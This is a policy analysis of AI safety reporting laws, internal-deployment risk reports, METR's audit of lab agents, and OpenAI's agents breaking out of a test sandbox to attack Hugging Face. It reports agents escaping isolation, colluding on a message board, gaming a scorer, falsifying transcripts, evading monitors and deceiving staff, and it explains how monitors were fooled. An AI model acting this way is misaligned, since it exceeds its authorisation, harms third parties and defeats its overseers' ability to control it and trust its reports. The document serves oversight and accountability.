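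Others have since used the framework in the same way. After the break-in in July, safety experts again asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In his office's *Oversight Letter to OpenAI*, Representative Greg Casar asked how the company had classified the models involved, what safeguards that classification required and whether they were in place before the test began. Without a framework, he could still have asked whether OpenAI had been careful, but that question would have been much easier to answer.

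SB 53 is only partly responsible for these disclosures, because OpenAI was publishing much of this material anyway. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI wrote before the law took effect, committed the company to publishing its findings with each frontier model. The law gives OpenAI a stronger reason to keep publishing and makes it riskier to hide a weakness. However, a company that openly admits a weakness, as OpenAI did with its asynchronous monitoring, gives its critics their best evidence. The attorney general could reduce that problem by treating candid admissions more leniently than misleading statements.

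The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose good ones. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't think the companies should either. She points to American accounting standards, which are written by an expert non-profit supervised by a federal regulator. Illinois's outside audits, which begin in 2028, will address only part of her concern. An auditor could have determined whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed misalignment safeguards, but would have little to check in a framework with almost no commitments.

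## Risk reports on models used inside the company, and who checks them

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for six weeks when the company announced it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses cases like these to argue that companies should report separately on the models they run internally. SB 53 requires release reports only when a company makes a model available to a third party, so they don't cover the internal use before that.

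Models can also do more damage inside a company than outside it. Staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal agent may be able to read private code or launch training runs. If the agent sabotaged safety research or corrupted its successor's training data, the damage could carry over into later models.

Outsiders would probably not notice a problem with a model used only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal products don't generate the user complaints, press coverage and independent research that public ones do. The paper contrasts AI companies with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data.

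### What the laws require

Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. The company can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. New York's rule, which takes effect in January 2027, is almost the same, but the Department of Financial Services must agree to a different schedule, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). DWT suggests that companies consider asking for a less frequent schedule.

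Even a summary every three months is slow. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after it started using the model internally. If a company did the same with a model it started using the day after filing a summary, the public would hear about the model seven weeks before the next summary was due.

Companies also decide most of what goes into a summary. The state's submission page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, repeats the wording of the statute and adds no instructions on content. The statute doesn't even define "internal use", and readers have understood it quite differently:

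- Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) suggests that it may refer to updates or modifications to a model.
- Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the company that developed it.
- Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, even if the public can use it too.

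A company whose engineers used its public chatbot to write training code would have to report that use under the last definition but probably not under the second.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal-use assessments public and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed both provisions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). There is a case for secrecy, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help someone get past them. But the California Legislature's final text requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and not the summaries of internal-use assessments, so the office could leave an alarming summary unread without breaking the law. Its yearly public report doesn't have to cover the summaries either.

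SB 53's ban on misleading statements seems to cover these private summaries too. But California would struggle to spot a misleading summary because it receives no underlying test data and, as Kwon and Casper note, has no independent means of checking. New York may do better in time, because its Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement that state's law and could specify what a summary must contain.

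The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. Signatories must describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing or overseeing other models. They must also guard against insider threats and against models copying themselves out of the company. However, the detailed reports are due when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper found that for a model used only internally, the AI Office would mostly see the company's general safety framework. Some lawyers could argue that building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, but the AI Act's boundaries are untested.

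### A proposed standard

Delaney and colleagues designed a reporting standard for use in California, New York and the EU. It covers models that misbehave on their own and employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with a model. For each threat, the company presents evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misbehaves | Scores on coding and AI research tests; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; records of past misbehaviour | Its permissions; monitoring; attempts to defeat the safeguards |
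| Insider misuses a model | Extra help with weapons or hacking, compared with public models | Background checks; security violations | Number of people with each level of access; logging; approval rules |

The company then makes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to fail first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity are strongest when people regularly test the safeguards by attacking them. Motive will probably matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes act as if they share their developers' aims when they don't.

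A company would have 14 days to update its safety case after deploying a riskier model internally or having a serious incident it did not foresee. Quarterly reports would catch small changes that add up. The material on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since a thief could use it. Delaney and colleagues also advise companies to consider whether a misbehaving AI might read the public version.

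A good report under this standard presents the best arguments against its own conclusion, states what is uncertain and explains any missing evidence. A report would be weak if, for example, it said only that monitors watch the company's agents and have found nothing serious. Delaney and colleagues would also ask what fraction of known bad behaviour the monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms.

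Suppose monitors examine 70 percent of agent activity and catch 80 percent of the misbehaviour that testers plant in it. They would then catch 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, of all misbehaviour, if the planted cases resemble real ones and the unmonitored activity resembles the monitored activity. A quarter with 28 confirmed incidents would imply about 50 in total, 22 of them undetected, an estimate that readers of the weak report could not make.

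One part of the standard looks too lenient, because a company need only show that its internal model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. This is reasonable for a single model, but releasing a riskier model raises the baseline for the next one. If each new model is 5 percent riskier than the last and the company then releases it, the risk after ten models is about 1.63 times the original level (1.05^10), even though every report could truthfully describe the increase as small.

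Charnock and colleagues propose four groups of questions, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Several answers would be numbers that an official could track over time, such as how long agents work without human steering, or what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would also state which uses they prohibit and what they plan to do if a model behaves worryingly. Delaney and colleagues ask for much more information about insiders but less about what happens after an alarm, so a regulator would benefit from borrowing from both.

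Neither list includes detection delay. Delaney and colleagues want to know how often monitors run, which sets a lower limit on the delay, but an hourly monitor is little help if nobody reads its alerts for days.

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how the laws treat internal models. The two proposals would narrow them without closing them.

| Gap in the laws | What the proposals offer | What remains |
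|---|---|---|
| Unclear which internal models count | A definition in each proposal | The definitions differ, and no law has adopted either |
| Fixed reporting dates for systems that change constantly | Delaney and colleagues: updates within 14 days. Charnock and colleagues: new test scores after a major update or every 90 days | The company decides which changes are big enough |
| Officials depend on the company's own account | Much more detail, with sensitive material going to regulators or trusted outsiders | Somebody still has to check it |

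### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Many of Delaney and colleagues' recommendations formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already publish. In its Risk Report of February 2026, produced under its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic considers whether a model could sabotage the company from within. Anthropic tests its defences by training some models to sabotage or deceive and checking whether its monitors and other controls catch them. These tests are better evidence that the defences work than a low alert count, although a model trained to misbehave may act differently from one that came to misbehave by accident.

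In the February report, Anthropic also acknowledges that its ASL-3 security standard is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, because defending against them would take more investment than the company had yet made. Few companies would volunteer this, and this disclosure is more useful to a regulator than another good test score.

In April, Anthropic published a risk update on Mythos Preview. The company disclosed that it had accidentally trained the model against its chain of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem. Such training is dangerous because it can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of the notes that monitors read. Anthropic said it was unsure how much the mistake had affected the model's reasoning.

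Delaney and colleagues count at least two separate accidents of this kind, which affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, argued that the repetition showed Anthropic's processes were inadequate. Their objection goes beyond the risk from any one model, because a company can assess each model carefully and still lack a reliable way to avoid repeating a mistake.

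METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's assessments, including a Risk Report's section on automated AI research. When METR reviewed a report on sabotage risk, Anthropic shared "pre-existing internal materials" and answered written and spoken questions, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR could therefore challenge Anthropic's reasoning, but it depended on Anthropic for much of the evidence.

### METR's inspection of four companies

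For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how the companies used those models. The report was published in May 2026 and covers February and March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls it the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development so far. METR wrote the *Progress Report* partly for donors, so it had a reason to praise its own work, but the access does seem to have been unusually broad.

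METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It investigated three things:

- **What the agents could do.** METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their internal use. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts weeks, such as recreating a complex program without seeing its code. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
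- **Whether they would attempt harm.** Faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.
- **Whether safeguards would stop them.** The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and an agent could in principle disable or fool them.

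METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR also expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### The 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions.

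| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own tests of models the companies shared | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Participating companies, anonymously | 2 |

The list is useful as a collection of examples, but not for calculating a rate. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating and picked the 18 that looked most interesting in a quick review. For the public cases, an AI agent searched company documents, and METR included every incident with enough detail. Google and Meta account for none of the public cases, while nearly half the list comes from Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic may only be describing its incidents more fully, in which case ranking companies by this list would penalise it for being more open.

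METR sorted the incidents into four severity tiers according to how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop each one. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each tier, although seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself. This flaw is minor because the tiers matter more than the order within them, but another company's model could have done the ranking.

None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is only limited reassurance, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on such a list. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The 18 cases METR found are stronger evidence on this point because it ran those tests itself, but an agent in a test may have less opportunity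 to cause trouble than one with access to a company's real systems.

### What METR had to take on trust

METR thought that monitors that read a model's reasoning would probably work, because the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. It had good evidence for part of this, including details of how the models were built and tests of how they performed without written reasoning. It also relied on companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. But Anthropic's accidents show that a company could honestly give METR this assurance and still have unintentionally damaged the reasoning that its monitors depend on.

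The descriptions of monitoring also came largely from the companies. The main exception was at Anthropic, where David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks testing some of the company's monitoring and security systems from inside. Posing as a misbehaving model, he disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But he had planned his attacks in private notes. If the monitors could have read those notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, they would have caught him almost immediately. METR therefore thinks it would be very hard for current models to do what he did.

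This conclusion again depends on models' reasoning staying readable, and it applies only to Anthropic. METR's account describes no comparable stay at Google, Meta or OpenAI, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic's monitors are better or worse than theirs.

### New questions or old figures

California's law requires a summary of "any assessment" a company has made, so the company can comply by repackaging what it already has. A manager could have a junior employee shorten an existing document every three months and never read the result. Even a serious outside review can start with figures the company collected for its own purposes, as when Anthropic used existing materials for METR's sabotage review. This isn't necessarily bad, because a reviewer may notice something the staff missed.

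There is some evidence that outside testers find new problems. Rein found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to Charnock and colleagues, government testers in Britain and the United States found ways round the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use against misuse, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. In each case, outsiders had the access they needed to try an attack. A written summary would probably not have revealed these problems, because the companies didn't know about them.

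A system card assesses one model around the time of its release, whereas METR asked what all the agents inside a company could do during a given period. To answer that question, a manager would need to know which agents were running, what they could access, and who would notice if some of them kept going after their task had ended. A dashboard of model test scores might not include this information.

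Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. A quarterly summary might have a similar effect if staff believed a capable official would read it and ask awkward questions, but it would have much less effect if they thought it would be filed unread.

Companies' own records would provide better evidence. Investigators could check whether a question in a report led to a new measurement, and whether a manager then restricted a model because of it. Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before deploying it internally, including checks for deliberate underperformance on dangerous tasks. The review gave the company some of the evidence while it could still delay the deployment. It is unclear whether any reporting duty prompted the review, and California's confidentiality rules make it hard for outsiders to learn whether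 the summaries have influenced any such decision.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Rein's stay is the best guide so far to what such evaluators could achieve. An evaluator who works inside a company can test a monitor instead of reading a description of it, and can talk to the engineers who receive its alerts. A permanent evaluator could also check a month later whether the company had fixed any faults they found.

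Embedded evaluators are in a weaker position than nuclear inspectors because they have no legal right to be on site. The developer may decide which systems they can see and which findings the public can read, and it could end their access after an unwelcome report. Evaluators who want to be invited back have some reason to soften their criticism. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving evaluators a right of access and letting them report directly to the state office that receives the quarterly summaries. The office could then compare the summaries with the evaluators' findings.

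## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: early warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, two months after METR reported on agents at OpenAI and three other AI companies, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents left a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

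OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May, but different people saw each sign. The tests continued until 19 July, apart from a short break early that month.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

The earliest warning came months before the break-in, when two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) quotes the New York Times report of this exchange in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The Times saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards rests on the employees' anonymous accounts.

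On 12 May, an agent in training left a message on an internal service that supplies software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. More messages followed, and agents that were supposed to be working separately began using the service as a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's report doesn't identify the team or say how the team interpreted this, whom it told or whether it decided anything.

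On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test that later led to the break-in. They correctly concluded that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone senior heard about the alert.

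Late on 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 5 July, and this time responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version the next day. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that point or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

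Agents were back on the internet by the early hours of 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert at the company during those days. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

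The alert that finally prompted a response came on 19 July and did not directly concern Hugging Face. Agents had started attacking OpenAI's own systems, and the security tool detected unusual account activity. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reported.

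On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. Without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI could not be reasonably sure that its agents were the attackers. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, although California law did not require it to report the break-in.

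### Fifty-four days

| Event | Days until the break-in began on 11 July | Days until the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Team sees the message board, about 26 May | 46 | 54 |
| Security alert, 27 June | 14 | 22 |
| Responders find the takeover of the package service, 5 July | 6 | 14 |
| Break-in begins, 11 July | 0 | 8 |

The detection delay for the break-in itself was nine days, from 11 July until OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. The disclosure delay was short, as OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

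Detection delay is a poor measure of OpenAI's early failure. The internal team saw agents reaching the internet at about the time they first did it, so a dashboard could have shown a detection delay of roughly zero, which would have looked like a success. OpenAI then lost 54 days because no one stopped the activity after it was seen. A more useful metric would have been the time from the first sighting to a decision by someone with the authority to stop the tests.

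### Missing monitoring, misreading or poor escalation

There are three plausible explanations for the delay, and each would call for a different repair:

- **Missing monitoring:** OpenAI was not measuring the behaviour that mattered.
- **Misreading:** staff had the information but did not realise how serious it was.
- **Poor escalation:** someone understood the danger, but the warning did not reach a person who could stop the tests.

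According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a post of 29 October that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in these tests. Its monitoring of models' chains of thought had concentrated on agents that write code inside the company. The tests were meant to find out what a model can do when nothing blocks it, which was a good reason to remove some safeguards. That doesn't explain why the monitors were inactive, because a monitor can watch an agent without blocking it.

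OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors switched on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. This is encouraging but probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had expanded them after learning what these agents did. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the result.

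The replay also leaves some doubt about which event counts as the escape. OpenAI's timeline shows that after the restart, agents first reached the internet more than 76 hours before Hugging Face's systems first leaked data to them. The replay therefore seems to start from a later step, and it is unclear whether the monitors would have caught that first access. Still, the agents wrote about cheating so openly in their reasoning that a competent monitor would probably have noticed something.

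OpenAI also had useful data that it had not analysed. After the break-in, it searched the stored reasoning from a training run that had helped produce the main model, and found that the model probed forbidden parts of its environment more often as the run went on. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). The number of unsolved tasks might have been an easily measured leading indicator, since agents with impossible tasks had the most reason to cheat.

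The company heard nothing between 8 and 19 July because monitoring was missing. The earlier delays must have had another cause, since people saw the message board in May and June without the new monitors.

The alert of 27 June looks more like a case of misreading. Responders had the main facts right but still let the run continue. They may have thought the test was working as intended, since an alert about hacking seems normal during a hacking test. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons or say how many other alerts they handled that month. If hundreds had been harmless, letting one more run continue would look less careless.

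That defence is weaker for 5 July, when responders found a complete takeover of the package service. OpenAI treated the takeover as a software flaw and repaired it. But the main model had trained while the old message board and a route to the internet were available, and it had apparently learned to look for both, a habit that rebuilding the service did not address. Managers at the Texas City refinery made a similar mistake with their near misses.

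The best evidence of poor escalation is that OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not know about the message board on 6 July, although an internal team had seen it about 41 days earlier and on-call responders had identified it nine days earlier. OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 17 July also suggests that the information had not spread. It asked whether OpenAI's data was safe, but a company that suspected its own agents would have had more urgent questions.

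But staff may fail to pass on a fact because they don't understand why it is dangerous. The team that saw the board in May may have thought it was a curiosity. Outsiders would need to see what the staff wrote to one another to tell whether they misread what they saw or escalated it poorly. OpenAI's report contains essentially no employee reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

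A court case may produce more evidence. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its security and monitoring, alleging among other things that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Ignoring signs is different from missing them, and internal messages would help to show which accusation is true. The state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices in question, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

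The two employees who sent the emails understood a danger and told the right people, who overruled them, much as OpenAI's leaders overruled the testers of the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users. None of the three explanations fits this case. If the Times account is right, the monitoring was missing partly by choice.

On the available evidence, poor escalation probably did the most damage. By 6 July, people at OpenAI knew that agents in separate tests were communicating, some had reached the internet without permission, and agents had taken over an internal service. Someone who knew all three facts would have had a strong case for delaying the restart. But the executives' reported answer to the emails suggests that even a well-informed leader might have gone ahead with it to meet the release schedule.

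### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on the same day as the company's report. OpenAI did not pay them for the assessment but gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Once the attack gathered pace, over 90 percent of the agents active on the board took part. The participants recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but wanted to help their "peers" and expected the results to be useful.

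According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's report gives the usual account, that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, but according to the inquiry they had already found a way to produce the answers within hours. The motive matters because a manager who believes that agents are stealing answers will lock up the answers, but if agents are trying to fool the scorer, every score from the test becomes doubtful, including those OpenAI uses to decide how dangerous a model is.

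Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the researchers received. The falsifications the researchers found seemed to be small experiments and were easy to spot, but the researchers couldn't rule out more skillful ones that they had missed.

OpenAI set the dates for the inquiry at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The parties also agreed to leave out several questions:

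- how effective OpenAI's safeguards were
- how far the agents had compromised other systems
- whether OpenAI had investigated the incident well, and whether its planned remedies would work
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern

The inquiry therefore provides very little information about the warnings. The dates it covers exclude the May observation and the July 19 alert. They include the June 27 alert, but the researchers were studying the agents' decisions, not the staff's. Almost everything the public knows about who saw which warnings comes from OpenAI's report, which Wijk and colleagues did not see before publication and did not try to verify.

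### Objections to the inquiry

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) praise OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that it chose the investigators and decided what they could see. The three investigators had six days to review more than a million message-board entries and over a thousand transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. They couldn't question the experimental model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved.

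Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. They report that Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and that they couldn't rule out that it had lied. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, but the researchers could tell readers in a statement at the top if important material was missing. They wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, apart from redactions marked in the text. One of these redactions covers how OpenAI trained and used the experimental model.

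Cruise commissioned an inquiry after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The lawyers who ran it were less independent than METR and Redwood, but they investigated what the staff had known and decided. METR and Redwood spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but mostly about the agents and the data.

Limited access can be defended because the alternative was probably no outside inquiry at all. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice and gave them much more data. Greenblatt said their understanding "shifted greatly" during the last visit. This supports both sides, because the extra access clearly improved the findings, but if OpenAI had ended the inquiry after two days, the public would have received a worse account from the same respected researchers.

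Early access was also valuable. The researchers reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company identified its agents as the likely attackers, while its staff were still working out what had happened. A public inquiry would have taken longer to set up and might have found fewer people who remembered the details. Limited access was better than none, mainly because it led to a different explanation of the agents' goals. An agreement that also covered the warnings and safeguards would have been much better. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers, argued that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies to volunteer such access.

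### OpenAI's remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Effect it could have had |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests | Missing monitoring | Alerts during the ExploitGym runs |
| A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity | Misreading and poor escalation | A clear duty to report communication between separate agents, which staff saw in May and June |
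| A pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false | Misreading | A different default on 27 June |
| Named teams, with clear rules about who can pause work and approve a restart | Poor escalation | A better-informed decision on 7 July |
| Offline test environments and tools that stop tests quickly | None of the three | Less damage when warnings fail |

The 30-minute rule is probably the best of these, because staff no longer have to prove that something is dangerous before they stop it. But if too many alerts are false, staff will feel pressure to dismiss them quickly, since every pause delays somebody's research. OpenAI could check for this by reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts each month.

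According to The Tribune, the new monitoring covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For other models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it covers most workloads. The experimental model that led the attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI rates it below Astra, a similar model today would fall into the group with incomplete coverage.

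The new system gives OpenAI a way to estimate how much its monitoring misses, which companies often don't know. The first stage searches for worrying patterns inside the model and passes suspicious activity to a more careful reviewer. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also passes on a random 5 percent of the activity that the first stage did not flag. If the reviewer found four real cases in that sample, there would be about 80 in all the unflagged activity (4 / 0.05), assuming the reviewer recognises every real case it sees.

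The system has had at least one real success. In September, a model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors caught it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The detection is better evidence than the replay because it did not rely on hindsight.

OpenAI also rebuilt its test environments to work offline and used its strongest models to attack them. Those models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI was right to run these tests, but the results suggest that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

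David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, argues that the company tends to fix safety problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The remedies partly fit his description. Most would have worked well against the events of May to July, but none would stop executives from again overruling a warning in order to keep a release on schedule.

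### An internal audit function

Gomez and colleagues (2025) proposed an internal audit function for AI developers. Banks and other large companies have long had one. Internal auditors are employees who check whether their company's controls work. They normally report to the board of directors so that the managers they examine can't suppress the findings.

Internal audit mainly addresses poor escalation. An auditor with access to every team's records could have compared the May observation with the June alert and the July takeover, and asked why the incident-response leaders knew about only one of them. The two worried employees could also have taken their concerns to the auditor after the executives turned them down. OpenAI's board already has a Safety and Security Committee, but it meets periodically and can consider only what somebody brings to it.

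Auditors could also find missing monitoring by comparing a list of everything the company runs with a list of everything it monitors. That would have exposed the gap in ExploitGym before any agent misbehaved. Auditors would help less with misread alerts, because they would see an alert weeks later, too late to correct the judgement of the person on call.

Internal audit is usually slow. A team that reviewed test security every three months could easily have missed the whole 54 days, so AI developers would need auditors who can see incidents as staff record them. Auditors also depend on the company for their pay and promotion, and a board that wants a model released on time may not welcome their advice any more than the executives did.

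## Why California did not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in

When managers at an AI developer overlook a warning, a reporting requirement could alert someone outside the company. California has required reports of critical safety incidents since January 2026, but the state agency that receives them concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify as one. OpenAI announced the attack anyway. California alleges that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed most of its agents' other escapes by mid-November.

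### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of event that a frontier developer must report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a similar break-in could go unreported there too after their laws take effect in January 2027.

| Kind of event | Harm required | The Hugging Face break-in |
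|---|---|---|
| Model theft: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), alters them or takes them | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Catastrophe: harm results from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below this level |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Agents escaped, but no known injury |
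| Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Because of the harm requirements, the loss-of-control category didn't apply when OpenAI's agents broke into another company without hurting anyone. Oddly, if an escaped agent broke one person's wrist, the category would apply and its developer would have to report the incident.

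California's deadline is 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, so its report would have been due by 4 August if the break-in had qualified.

### Did the agents' deception qualify?

Only the deception category could have covered the break-in, and an event must meet all three of its conditions. Arnold and Llerena wrote in Lawfare in July that the break-in might meet each condition but was not certain to meet any of them.

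The agents arguably deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen information, but they could also be described as using every available means to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

METR and Redwood published better evidence on 26 August, reporting that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they also found agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, while making less effort to avoid humans. Evading OpenAI's own checks comes close to the statute's wording about subverting a developer's "controls or monitoring". This condition was probably met, but the agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, and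 a court might want proof that they meant to mislead OpenAI.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exception is for tests designed to elicit the behaviour in question, and Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

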